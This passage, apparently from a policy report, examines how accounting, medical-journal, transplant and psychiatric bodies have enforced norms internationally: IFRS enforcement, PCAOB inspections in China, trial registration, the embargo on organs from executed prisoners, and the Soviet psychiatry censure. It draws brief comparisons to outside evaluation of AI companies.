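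Germany's arrangement is especially relevant to professional associations because it used a private panel, set up in July 2005, to examine listed companies' accounts. The panel had no official powers and companies could refuse to cooperate, but it could refer a case to the state regulator, which then took action. In each of its first two years it reviewed about 130 companies, 15 percent of those listed, and found errors in roughly a third. Compliance can therefore lag far behind adoption even in a rich country with professional auditors.

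The study covered 56 countries and 613,752 quarterly observations of individual companies from 2001 to 2009. Its central equation can be written as:

Liquidity = β₀ + β₁ (IFRS, five countries) + β₂ (IFRS, rest of EU) + β₃ (IFRS, outside EU) + controls + fixed effects

Each IFRS term switches from 0 to 1 after a company's first financial year under the compulsory standards ends. The controls are the company's size, how often its shares change hands and how much their price varies. The fixed effects absorb lasting differences between countries and industries, and anything that affected all companies in the same group of countries in the same quarter. The liquidity measure rises when trading becomes more costly, so a negative β means liquidity improved.

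The researchers relied largely on differences in companies' financial years to separate the effect of reporting from that of other events. A company whose year ended in December 2005 counted as an IFRS company from the first quarter of 2006, while one whose year ended in June 2006 counted from the third. If some other event had made trading cheaper across a country in early 2006, both companies should have benefited at once, whereas a change due to reporting should reach the second company later. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers compared companies only with others in the same country and quarter and controlled for five EU financial directives. The improvement remained, which made coincidence an unlikely explanation.

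They then compared countries that changed the standard, the enforcement, or both.

| Countries | Accounting standard | Enforcement | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, UK | Switched to IFRS | Tightened at the same time | Up 18–23 percent |
| Rest of the EU | Switched to IFRS | No substantial change at the switch | No significant change |
| IFRS countries outside the EU | Switched to IFRS | No substantial change at the switch | No significant change |
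| Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey and others | Switched to IFRS | Tightened at another time | Up about 16 percent, after enforcement changed |
| Japan | Kept its own standards | Tightened in 2005 | Up about 15 percent |

Two further comparisons dealt with the remaining explanations. Australia did not gain from IFRS, although its enforcement had long resembled Britain's, and neither did other countries with good regulators and no change in enforcement. This counts against the idea that IFRS helped wherever institutions were strong. Companies that had already used IFRS voluntarily gained when it became compulsory, but only in the five countries. They gained about as much as first-time users, although they had little or nothing to change in their accounts.

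Christensen and colleagues concluded that IFRS was unlikely to be even an important cause of the improvement in liquidity. The Japanese result is the hardest for defenders of IFRS to explain, because enforcement improved liquidity there without IFRS. But Japan is a single country, and its reforms differed from Europe's.

The study has other limits. Germany also tightened its regulation of auditors in 2005, so "enforcement" may include several reforms. The researchers had to judge which changes were substantial, and outside the EU only about 30 percent of the authorities they surveyed replied. Countries chose when to tighten enforcement, so the same measures might do less elsewhere. Liquidity reflects traders' confidence, which is only indirect evidence about the accounts. The researchers also could not rule out that a common standard made tighter enforcement easier to introduce in Europe.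 Even so, adopting the rules alone seems to have given investors little they valued.

### China and the United States keep their own rules

China brought its accounting standards close to IFRS without adopting IFRS itself. Its finance ministry issued new standards in 2006, and listed companies had to use them from 2007. China kept some exceptions. Under IFRS, for instance, a company may reverse an earlier write-down of a factory if its value recovers. China's rule was stricter and banned such reversals, which managers had used to move profits from one year to another.

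The exception for state-owned companies served the government more directly. Accounting standards normally require a company to disclose dealings with related parties, such as a sister company under the same owner, because the two can trade at prices that no independent buyer would accept. China's government, which controls thousands of companies, decided that state ownership alone did not make two of them related parties. A state steelmaker therefore did not have to report its purchases from a state mine merely because the state owned both. The government had a practical argument, since a literal rule would have made nearly every large company in the country a related party of the others, but investors lost information about where the state might be moving money.

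In 2009 the IASB relaxed its disclosure rule for government-controlled companies, which moved the international standard closer to China's. These companies could give less detail but still had to disclose significant transactions.

The United States did not adopt IFRS for its own companies. Its Financial Accounting Standards Board agreed in 2002 to work with the IASB to bring the two sets of rules together, and in 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, stopped requiring foreign companies that used IFRS to restate their results under American rules. The SEC also considered IFRS for American companies, but in 2012 its staff ended their review without recommending it. American companies would have had to pay for the switch, and their loan contracts and much of the surrounding law referred to the existing rules. The country also had the world's largest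 capital market and could attract foreign money without changing its standards, so other governments' main reason for adopting IFRS hardly applied.

### The dispute over Chinese audit files

Chinese companies that list in New York have to use American accounting rules or IFRS, so the two countries shared standards for these companies, but not inspections. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, including firms abroad. Its inspectors choose an audit, read the working papers in which the auditors recorded their checks, and question the staff. China refused to let them do this on its territory, citing sovereignty and state secrets, although many of the auditors belonged to the same four networks that audit American companies.

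A 2013 agreement allowed the two sides to exchange some documents in enforcement cases, but it did not lead to regular inspections. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that staff had fabricated about $300 million in sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. According to a 2021 SEC document, the Act requires the board to determine whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. Companies that use those firms must first make additional disclosures. If the obstruction lasted three years in a row, the SEC would have to ban trading in their shares.

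In December 2021 the board formally found that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* reported that about 200 companies faced removal from American exchanges. China's securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the board in August 2022. Erica Williams, then the board's chair, said it gave inspectors complete access to working papers and staff with "no loopholes and no exceptions", as quoted in Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. The Accountant reported that under the agreement the board alone selects which firms and audits to inspect.

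Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Beijing may have wanted to put its most sensitive files out of reach before opening the rest.

In December 2022 the board announced that it had received full access and withdrew its earlier findings. Williams said this was "only possible because of the leverage Congress created", according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. The timing supports her, since China had refused for more than a decade and agreed within two years of the Act. Congress then shortened the deadline for a trading ban from three years to two.

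Vedder Price's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* explains that the board's decision was about access, not audit quality. The first inspection reports, published in May 2023, covered KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined, compared with about 40 percent of the audits they inspected worldwide that year. Eight audits are too few for a reliable comparison, and the board tends to choose risky audits to inspect. But the auditors had been working to American standards for years, and nobody outside China had been able to see how often they fell short.

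In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates* page. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over the firm's audits of Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

The access still depends on pressure. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance on audit deal*, 2026). In October 2026 the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the board. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a deputy finance minister (China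 Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). The American side repeated that it would not lower its inspection standards in China (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

The American government could gain access that the accounting standards and audit networks had not provided, because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. AI companies that let outside evaluators work on their premises do so by agreement, without a comparable threat.

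### What accountancy bodies owe their federation

The professional associations that started this process still have their own organisation, the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). Founded in 1977, it has around 180 member bodies in more than 130 countries, including the Chinese and American institutes. Members accept seven Statements of Membership Obligations, which cover quality reviews of audit firms, education, auditing standards, ethics, public-sector accounting, the investigation and discipline of accountants, and IFRS.

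Where an IFAC member controls a matter itself, such as its code of ethics, it must bring its rules into line with the international standard. Where a government or regulator decides, the member must use its best endeavours to persuade them to adopt the standard, much as the IASC's founders promised in 1973. Members assess themselves against each statement and write an action plan, which IFAC reviews and publishes.

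A body that makes no effort risks suspension or removal. There seems to be no public count of how often IFAC has imposed either penalty, and the rules make a clear breach unlikely. The American institute can meet its obligation on IFRS even though American companies may not use the standards in their domestic filings, because the SEC makes that decision. The Chinese institute could likewise remain a member while Beijing kept foreign inspectors out. Suspension would also punish accountants for their government's choices and deprive IFAC of its main channel for persuading that government.

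IFAC's role in writing rules has shrunk too. The boards that set international auditing and ethics standards operated within IFAC until 2023, when they moved to a separate foundation. Regulators had complained for years that the profession had too much influence over the rules for its own work.

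## Controlling publication and conferences: medicine

Doctors have enforced some norms on one another without waiting for legislation, because they control things other doctors need. Researchers need journals, and surgeons with international ambitions need invitations to congresses and membership of the leading societies. Medical journal editors used this power in 2004 to make researchers register their clinical trials. Transplant surgeons used the same power from about 2006 against Chinese colleagues who transplanted organs from executed prisoners.

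### The Declaration of Helsinki

Both campaigns drew on rules from the World Medical Association (WMA), the federation of national medical associations. Its best-known text is the Declaration of Helsinki, which sets out the duties of doctors who do research on people. The WMA adopted it in 1964 and has revised it many times, most recently in October 2024. Under the declaration, participants must give informed consent, their welfare comes before the interests of science, and an independent committee must approve the plan before the research starts.

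The World Medical Association cannot punish a researcher who breaks the Declaration of Helsinki, so it depends on others to do so. In 1975 it revised the declaration to say that journals should not accept reports of research that violated its principles. Editors came to expect a statement that an ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher without that approval now struggles to publish in a reputable journal.

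Governments have borrowed from the World Medical Association's (WMA) Declaration of Helsinki but kept control of their own rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to accept foreign drug trials that followed the declaration. In 2008 it switched to a separate standard for good clinical practice, partly because the WMA could change the declaration without the FDA's consent.

### Why editors demanded registration

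If a company runs six trials of a drug, finds a benefit in two and publishes only those, a doctor who reads every published paper will conclude that the drug works. A researcher can also mislead with a single trial by measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that improved. A public register makes both tricks easier to detect if researchers enter the trial and its main outcome before enrolling the first patient.

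In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced a registration rule for clinical trials in *Clinical Trial Registration* (DeAngelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2004). Its 11 member journals, which included the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA and The Lancet, would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005. Researchers whose trials were already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register them. Early trials that only tested for toxicity or measured how the body handles a drug were exempt.

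The register had to be free to search, open to everyone and under non-profit management. Only ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, met the conditions at the time. The editors stressed that they spoke only for themselves, but they encouraged other journals to follow. According to *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008), companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared extra work and did not want competitors to see their plans.

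### What happened at the deadline

In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) counted the entries before and after the September deadline. All three worked at the National Library of Medicine.

| | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All registered studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Organisations registering studies | 667 | 1,969 |
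| Trials from universities, foundations and similar bodies | 273 | 4,825 |
| Trials from companies | 2,064 | 4,734 |
| Company studies outside the scope of US registration law | 77 | 1,348 |

The total rose by 73 percent in less than five months, and most of the increase came in the weeks around 13 September. The last row of the table is the best evidence that the editors caused it. American law already required companies to register trials, but only those testing treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions under an FDA application. Companies had no legal reason to register the other studies and had registered almost none before the summer.

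The rule also crossed borders without any government's help. By October, 59 percent of the universities, foundations and similar bodies in the register were outside the United States. Two years later the register held 36,249 trials from about 140 countries (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007, *Issues in the registration of clinical trials*). In June 2007 the ICMJE began to accept national registers that the World Health Organization (WHO) had approved, so a Chinese or Iranian researcher no longer had to use an American one.

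Companies registering trials had to name the treatment they were testing, but several wrote only "investigational drug". In *Update on Trials Registration* (May 2005), De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues warned that the journals would treat such entries as inadequate, and adopted a list of 20 required items that a WHO advisory group had drawn up. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 records of drug trials lacked a specific name. By October Merck had corrected all but one, while GlaxoSmithKline had fixed only 6 of its 53 vague records and Pfizer 4 of 22.

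Companies were also slow to state a trial's main outcome in advance, the information most useful for catching selective reporting. The register let them leave this field empty, and they did so for 24 percent of the trials they entered between May and October. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 records, but Novartis for only 8 of 239 and Roche for none of 13.

The surge did not last in Japan. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations in the country's main academic register also peaked around September 2005, but then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. They did not pick up even after April 2007, when applicants for health ministry research grants had to start registering their trials. Steady growth began only in 2009. Much of the 2005 peak was probably a backlog of old trials that researchers still wanted to be able to publish.

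### How registration became law

In 2007 Congress passed a law that extended compulsory registration to most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices and required sponsors to post the results. According to Zarin et al. (2016), the law's registration requirements reflect experience with the earlier statute and with the editors' policy. Detailed regulations followed in 2016. The FDA can fine sponsors who break the rules, and the National Institutes of Health can withhold grants. The World Medical Association added registration to the Declaration of Helsinki in 2008. Other governments have made their own rules.

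The editors acted first, but governments wanted much the same thing, and no state had to give up anything it valued. By May 2005 Congress was considering a bill to expand registration, and WHO was working towards a common standard.

### Late registration and changed outcomes

Editors could check compliance with the rule by comparing two dates, but many have not done so. According to *Trial Registration Numbers Are Underreported in Biomedical Publications*, 38 of 39 trial reports in ICMJE member journals in November 2010 included a registration number. In other journals that said they followed the committee's rules, 95 of 190 reports (50 percent) included one, only slightly higher than the 45 percent in journals that had not said so.

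The most recent evidence comes from The BMJ, which rejects trials that researchers registered late. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials with deficient registration that researchers had submitted to the journal between 2019 and 2021. Researchers had registered 146 of them after enrolling the first patient, with a median delay of 193 days, and another 23 were not in any register. Other journals later published 155 of the 176, including 96 in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's rules. Only about one in six of the published papers openly disclosed the problem.

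The BMJ also asks authors whether they registered their trials in advance. Of 72 who answered and whose trials were registered late, 60 wrongly said they had. Some may have misunderstood the question. Several members of the research team work for The BMJ, which benefits from looking stricter than its rivals, but anyone can check registration dates.

Researchers who register a trial late may have seen some results before declaring what they were looking for. Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, studied trials in leading journals of American specialist societies. Of the 439 registered trials, 67 were registered so late that researchers could already have seen data on the main outcome. Results were favourable in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones. This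 difference does not prove that registration makes researchers more honest, since careful researchers may be more likely to register.

Even researchers who register a trial on time can change its outcomes later. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* covers 362 trials in gastroenterology and liver journals from 2017 to 2021. In more than a quarter of them, the published main outcome did not match the registered one. Among 56 mismatched trials registered on time, 32 had changes that favoured a statistically significant result. Such changes are not always suspicious. In 150 trials examined in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, only 10.6 percent of the outcomes in the latest records were identical to the original entries, but many of the edits only added detail.

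Compliance has improved despite these gaps. Blanco and colleagues cite a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3 percent in 2009 to 21 percent in 2013, and later studies that found rates of 59 percent in rheumatology and 69 percent among Swiss trials. The samples differ too much to measure the trend precisely. Some fields are far behind. *Trial characteristics, geographic distribution, and selected methodological issues of 1425 infertility trials* reports that half of the infertility trials published between 2012 and 2023 were unregistered.

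An editor's refusal is a strong penalty when the author cannot publish elsewhere, but most of the authors The BMJ rejected found another journal, within a median of 12 months. Drug companies still need journals because doctors and regulators expect published trials, whereas an AI company can announce a model on its own website.

### Organs from executed prisoners

Chinese hospitals built their transplant programmes when the country had almost no voluntary donors. According to *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* (Allison, Caplan and colleagues, 2015), hospitals transplanted about 120,000 organs between 1977 and 2009, but officials reported only 130 deceased donations. A 1984 regulation allowed doctors to take organs from executed prisoners if nobody claimed the body, the prisoner had volunteered or the family agreed. It also ordered officials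 to keep the practice secret. Hospitals made private arrangements with local courts and often ignored the rule on consent.

Chinese officials denied for years that transplant organs came from executed prisoners. In December 2005 Huang Jiefu, a liver surgeon and vice-minister of health, admitted that up to 95 percent did. International medical bodies objected because a prisoner facing execution cannot give free consent, and because a profitable organ trade could give officials a reason to execute more people.

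In May 2006 the council of the World Medical Association (WMA) demanded that the Chinese Medical Association, a member since 1997, condemn the transplanting of prisoners' organs and keep Chinese doctors from taking part. The WMA also called on China to stop the practice immediately. In 2007 a WMA delegation met Chinese officials and doctors in Beijing. That October, in a letter that the WMA published, the Chinese association accepted that doctors must not transplant prisoners' organs, except into members of the prisoner's immediate family.

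The promise was weak because the Chinese association did not run the courts, prisons or hospitals. It promised only to use "its influence" to strengthen management and prevent violations of government rules. That year, a year before the Beijing Olympics, the government had issued new regulations that banned organ sales and required written consent. It also cut the number of hospitals allowed to perform transplants from more than 600 to 164, but hospitals went on using prisoners' organs.

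The Transplantation Society, the main international body in the field, went further than the WMA. After Huang's admission, it began an embargo on Chinese doctors who took part in the practice. They could not join the society or present at its congresses, and it opposed publication of their work. The embargo applied to individual doctors, whereas critics of Soviet psychiatry had tried to expel an entire national society. A Chinese surgeon could, in principle, avoid the embargo by using only voluntary donors, though China had no national system for recruiting them before 2010.

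In spring 2008 the society and the International Society of Nephrology brought more than 150 doctors, officials and ethicists to Istanbul to agree on wider principles. *The declaration of Istanbul on organ trafficking and transplant tourism* (2008) defines organ trafficking as obtaining donors or organs through force, deception or payment to exploit people. Travelling abroad for a transplant becomes "transplant tourism" when it involves trafficking or the sale of organs, or when foreign patients use up organs and staff that local patients need. Participants wanted governments to ban both and to punish doctors who screened donors or transplanted organs for traffickers. They also wanted each country to find enough donors at home. They said little about executed prisoners, mentioning prisoners only among the vulnerable people whom traffickers might induce to become living donors.

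### From embargo to endorsement

China began a pilot scheme for voluntary donation in 2010. In 2013 the government required hospitals to allocate all donated organs through a national computer system, the China Organ Transplant Response System (COTRS). In November that year, 38 transplant hospitals signed a pledge in Hangzhou to stop using prisoners' organs. By March 2014 Huang was instead proposing to put organs from consenting prisoners into the voluntary system. Leaders of the Transplantation Society and the group that promotes the Istanbul declaration then told President Xi Jinping in an open letter that the world's doctors scorned China for using prisoners' organs.

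In December 2014 Huang announced that from 1 January 2015 hospitals would use only organs donated voluntarily by citizens. Allison and colleagues pointed out that no new law accompanied the announcement and that Huang continued to describe prisoners as eligible donors. In late January 2015 Huang told People's Daily that prisoners willing to atone by donating "should be encouraged". That November he told The New York Times that he had been speaking only philosophically.

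International bodies nonetheless welcomed the reform. The Transplantation Society invited Huang to lecture at its 2016 congress in Hong Kong, and he presented China's figures at the Vatican in February 2017. According to Chinese media, WHO, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Transplantation Society and the Istanbul group sent Huang a joint letter in July 2017 calling China's system "ethically proper". According to *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (Robertson, Hinde and Lavee, 2019), these bodies had relied mainly on pre-arranged visits to a few hospitals.

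Allison and colleagues thought that the embargo and dialogue had both contributed to the 2013 donation programme, even though they believed that prisoners' organs were still being used. Huang gave more weight to domestic politics, saying that the campaign against corruption had made the 2014 announcement possible. The two explanations are compatible, because foreign disapproval gave reformers like Huang an argument, but they could act on it only when the leadership was willing.

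### What the journals published

The embargo depended on journal editors outside the Transplantation Society, and most of them did not apply it. Wendy Rogers, a professor of clinical ethics at Macquarie University in Sydney, led a team that searched English-language journals for papers published from January 2000 to April 2017 on heart, liver and lung recipients in mainland China. The team explained in The Medical Republic's *Whose hearts, livers and lungs are transplanted in China?* that it tested each paper against three professional standards. Journals should not publish research that uses material from executed prisoners, lacks ethics committee approval or lacks the donors' consent.

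The team found 445 papers covering 85,477 transplants. In 92.5 percent of the papers, the authors did not say whether any organs came from executed prisoners, and in 99 percent they did not say whether donors had consented. Yet 73 percent reported approval from an ethics committee. Editors had asked about ethics approval for decades, but few seem to have asked about the donors.

In 19 papers, the authors said that no prisoners' organs were involved, but these papers covered 2,688 transplants carried out before 2010, when China had no voluntary donor programme. This is stronger evidence than a paper's silence about where its organs came from, which does not prove that a particular organ came from a prisoner. Rogers and her colleagues called on journals to retract all the papers until they had investigated each one. Rogers told The Guardian, as Gizmodo reported, that "everyone seems to say,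 'It's not our job.'"

Journals retracted 15 Chinese transplant studies in response to such concerns. In one *Retraction* (2019), of a paper on cancers after liver transplants, PLOS ONE reported that the authors insisted all the organs were voluntary but sent no supporting documents. In another *Retraction* (2019), of a paper on hepatitis C, the authors sent donor consent forms and said they had taken no part in donation or surgery, but their ethics approval was dated after they had begun recruiting patients. Other editors did not retract the studies they questioned. The journal Renal Failure published an *Expression of concern* (2020) about a lung transplant study after its authors and their institutions did not respond.

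As late as August 2026, the journal Molecular Oncology retracted a 2012 paper on liver transplants performed between 2002 and 2007. Its notice, *RETRACTION* (2026), states that all the operations took place before China had a voluntary donation programme and that the authors did not reply to the publisher. The editors had also found duplicated graphs, so the source of the organs was not the only reason. A retraction 14 years after publication could have done little to deter the surgeons at the time.

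Chinese authors have since learned to include the missing statement. The ethics section of *Gut Microbiota Dysbiosis in BK Polyomavirus-Infected Renal Transplant Recipients*, for example, states that COTRS allocated every organ and that none came from executed prisoners. Editors abroad cannot check this because the COTRS records are closed to the public.

### Testing the official figures

Robertson and colleagues therefore checked the few totals that officials had released for signs of fabrication. Voluntary donation depends on accidents, diagnoses and the decisions of grieving families in many hospitals, so genuine annual totals should vary somewhat around any trend. An unusually exact fit to a simple formula would be suspicious.

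The researchers began with the figures for 2010 to 2016 that Huang had presented at the Vatican. They fitted a general quadratic curve:

y = ax² + bx + c

Here y is the number of deceased donors in a year, x is the number of years since 2010, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the curve to the data as closely as possible. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when the curve passes through every point and 0 when it does no better than the average of the data. R² was 0.9993 for donors, 0.9995 for kidney transplants and 0.9989 for liver transplants. The highest R² among 50 other countries was about 0.987.

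In July 2018 the head of COTRS, Wang Haibo, reported 5,146 donors for 2017. With this figure included, b and c shrank almost to nothing, which left a formula with only one parameter:

y = 108x²

The simpler formula fitted as well as the full one, with an R² of 0.9969. The researchers then tried every other total for 2017 between 4,950 and 5,350. The total that would have made b and c least useful was 5,160, only 14 away from the official figure. When they let the power vary instead of fixing it at 2, the new figure moved the best-fitting power from 2.07 to 2.01. They saw no reason why real donations should follow a whole-number power so closely.

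| Year | x | Official donors | 108x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| 2011 | 1 | 132 | 108 |
| 2012 | 2 | 433 | 432 |
| 2013 | 3 | 849 | 972 |
| 2014 | 4 | 1,702 | 1,728 |
| 2015 | 5 | 2,766 | 2,700 |
| 2016 | 6 | 4,080 | 3,888 |
| 2017 | 7 | 5,146 | 5,292 |
| 2018 | 8 | 6,316 | 6,912 |

The match is less exact than the R² values suggest. The official total for 2013 is 13 percent below the curve, and the 2018 total, published later, is 9 percent below. Robertson and colleagues considered the 2018 figure consistent with their model but conceded that it gave weaker support than the 2017 figure.

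R² also tends to be high for any series that grows steeply and smoothly, and low for a country whose donations stay roughly level, even if its records are genuine. The comparison with 50 countries is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although China also stood out when the researchers compared the average size of the errors. A state programme that adds hospitals according to a plan might grow more smoothly than most.

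The second set of records, from the Red Cross Society of China, is harder to explain innocently. Over ten days in March 2016, its running totals rose by 30 donors and 640 organs, or 21 organs per donor, which is medically impossible. The overall average had drifted below 2.75 organs per donor, and the jump brought it back to that level. Two other odd entries also returned the average to about 2.75. On the last day of 2015, the number of people registered as willing donors rose by exactly 25,000.

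Staff might have entered a backlog of cases late. Robertson and colleagues replied that the rules required hospitals to allocate every organ through COTRS, so there should have been no backlog. But hospitals had broken transplant rules before, which weakens this reply.

False totals would not show where the organs came from. Officials could have inflated the figures to make a modest voluntary programme look highly successful, or to hide prisoners' organs among the donations. The researchers cited separate evidence that some hospitals had recorded prisoners as volunteers. They also found genuine voluntary donation at several hospitals, often with large cash payments to poor families, and could not determine what share of organs came from each source.

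### Replies from China and the case for engagement

The Chinese Medical Association maintains that China completely banned the use of executed prisoners' organs from 1 January 2015. In a 2023 statement, reproduced in the World Medical Association's *WMA Resolution on Organ Donation in Prisoners* (2024), it credited the ban with helping China become second in the world in annual deceased donations. Huang argued that laws passed between 2007 and 2013 already required donations to be voluntary and traceable, and that the remaining problem had been enforcement. Officials also deny allegations by human rights groups and some researchers that hospitals have killed detained members of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, for their organs.

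The critics' affiliations are relevant to assessing their work. When the 2019 study appeared, Robertson was a researcher at the Australian National University and a fellow of the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, a Washington group that campaigns against communist governments. He also co-wrote the study that Rogers led, so the two best-known papers on the subject are not fully independent. Jacob Lavee is a heart transplant surgeon at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. These ties don't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat from the published totals, but they could influence which explanation the researchers find most plausible.

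Supporters of engagement argue that Chinese reformers needed foreign allies. Outsiders could train coordinators, help build an allocation system and give Huang's faction something to show for its efforts. The China Medical Board, an American foundation, granted nearly $2 million for the reforms, partly to build COTRS. A permanent boycott would also have punished surgeons who had switched to voluntary donors.

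The international bodies could have engaged with Chinese surgeons without endorsing them. By welcoming the surgeons back before anyone could inspect the records, they gave up their main way of pressing for access to them. In 2015, Allison and colleagues had proposed ending sanctions only after a law explicitly banned the use of prisoners' organs and international inspections followed.

The World Medical Association (WMA) has softened its language too. In October 2024 it removed China from the title of its 2006 resolution and addressed the text to all governments. The revised text mentions reports from China only "prior to 2014". The WMA still criticizes China in a separate resolution on human rights violations against the Uighurs.

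### Where states acted against transplant tourism

Several governments passed laws in line with the Istanbul declaration, which is not legally binding. Ambagtsheer, Zaitch and colleagues (2012), in *Cross-Border Quest*, reported that more than 100 transplant organisations had endorsed it and that Israel, the Philippines and China had introduced rules against transplant tourism. The dates make it hard to credit the declaration alone. Israel's parliament passed its transplant law in March 2008, weeks before the summit. Pakistan banned organ sales by ordinance in 2007 and made the ban permanent in 2010. The Philippines stopped foreigners from receiving kidneys from unrelated living Filipinos at about the time of the summit. Doctors in all three countries had already been pressing for change, and the declaration gave them international backing.

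In Israel, an effective way to control transplants abroad was to regulate the insurers that had been paying for them. Delmonico (2011) reports in *The Science and Social Necessity of Deceased Organ Donation* that the law barred insurers from funding illegal transplants, and that a court dismissed a claim against an insurer that had refused to pay for one in Kosovo. Israel also gave priority on the waiting list to people who had agreed to donate their own organs. Far fewer Israelis went abroad for kidneys in the following years. Delmonico was about to become president of the Transplantation Society and had reason to praise the results, but it is plausible that the insurance rule reduced travel, because few patients could afford the operation without insurance.

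Buying an organ is illegal in the Netherlands, but prosecutors can rarely act on a purchase made abroad, and they would have to prove that someone had profited. Ambagtsheer and colleagues interviewed 17 transplant doctors, coordinators and policy experts, who estimated that about four Dutch patients a year had kidney transplants abroad. Doctors disapproved, and many preferred not to know the details, but they still had to hand over medical records and treat patients who returned with complications.

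Pakistan's ban has been harder to enforce, and police have continued to uncover illegal kidney rings. Even so, Pakistan, like Israel and the Philippines, was restricting a private trade in which the state had no direct role. In China the organs came from the state's courts and prisons, so surgeons who wanted to follow the norm first needed the government to give up a supply it controlled.

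## Censure and expulsion: psychiatry and state abuse

More than two decades before the transplant embargo, psychiatrists tried to expel the Soviet Union's national society from their federation, the World Psychiatric Association (WPA), over the confinement of dissidents in mental hospitals. The WPA could also condemn the society in a resolution and ask it to explain particular cases. The WPA could not free a patient, or enter a hospital without the government's consent.

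An expelled society loses its vote, its place at world congresses and some of its standing at home, but expulsion also cuts the federation off from honest doctors in that country. If the society stays, its leaders can cite its membership as proof that foreign colleagues accept what they do.

### How Soviet psychiatry served the police

Police usually arrested a dissident for "anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda" or for slandering the state, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of Psychiatric Abuse in the USSR*. Investigators then sent the prisoner for a psychiatric examination, often at the Serbsky Institute in Moscow. A court heard the case in the defendant's absence and committed him to a special hospital run by the Interior Ministry. The authorities did not have to prove anything in open court or set a release date, and hospital staff could control the prisoner with drugs. Hundreds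 of dissidents were committed this way.

The best-known diagnosis was "sluggish schizophrenia", a supposedly slow or hidden form of the illness described by Andrei Snezhnevsky, whose Moscow school dominated Soviet psychiatry. A psychiatrist could find it in someone who seemed well. Some of Snezhnevsky's followers counted "excessive valuation of the West" as a symptom. At a 1983 congressional hearing, a State Department official said doctors had decided that the dissident Vladimir Borisov had a disturbed sense of orientation because he took the hospital for a concentration camp and the doctors for sadists (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, *Abuse of Psychiatry in the Soviet Union*, 1984). Former inmates reported that staff punished them with sulfazine, a drug that could cause a disabling fever for up to three days.

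Robert van Voren, a Dutch campaigner against the political abuse of psychiatry, thinks that the leaders knew what they were doing but that most ordinary psychiatrists, cut off from foreign colleagues, sincerely believed that opponents of the regime were ill (van Voren (2016), *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*). William Carpenter, an American psychiatrist who interviewed former patients in 1989, doubted that the diagnosis mattered much. He told Psychiatric News that officials could have misused any diagnostic manual, including the American one (*‘Hyperdiagnosis’ Found Pervasive*).

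### A two-vote censure

In 1971 the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled forensic reports on other dissidents to the West and asked psychiatrists to discuss them at the WPA's next world congress, in Mexico City. The congress did not take up the subject. Bukovsky went to prison, and the Soviet government deported him in 1976.

By then Western psychiatric societies were organising. KGB officials reported in September 1976 that 56 Western scientists had formed a committee in Geneva to raise the issue at the next congress, and that Britain's Royal College of Psychiatrists wanted delegates to condemn Soviet practice. The officials blamed "pro-Zionist elements" in the college, according to a document in the Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017). The KGB was apparently worried about the congress nearly a year in advance. In Moscow, a small working commission collected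 cases of abuse and sent the delegates an appeal. The authorities arrested all but one of its members within four years, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group.

At the 1977 congress in Honolulu, delegates adopted the Declaration of Hawaii, an ethical code that names no country and forbids compulsory treatment of people who are not mentally ill. They then voted 90 to 88 for a British motion censuring the Soviet Union, according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Left WPA Under Expulsion Threat*. An American proposal for a committee to review complaints from any country passed by 121 to 66.

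The censure passed only because larger national societies had more votes. Time's *Censuring The Soviets* reports that 19 of the 58 voting societies supported it. Soviet officials resented the weighting. As late as 1988, Georgy Morozov, the head of the Serbsky Institute, said the Soviet society would not seek to return until the WPA adopted a more "democratic" system.

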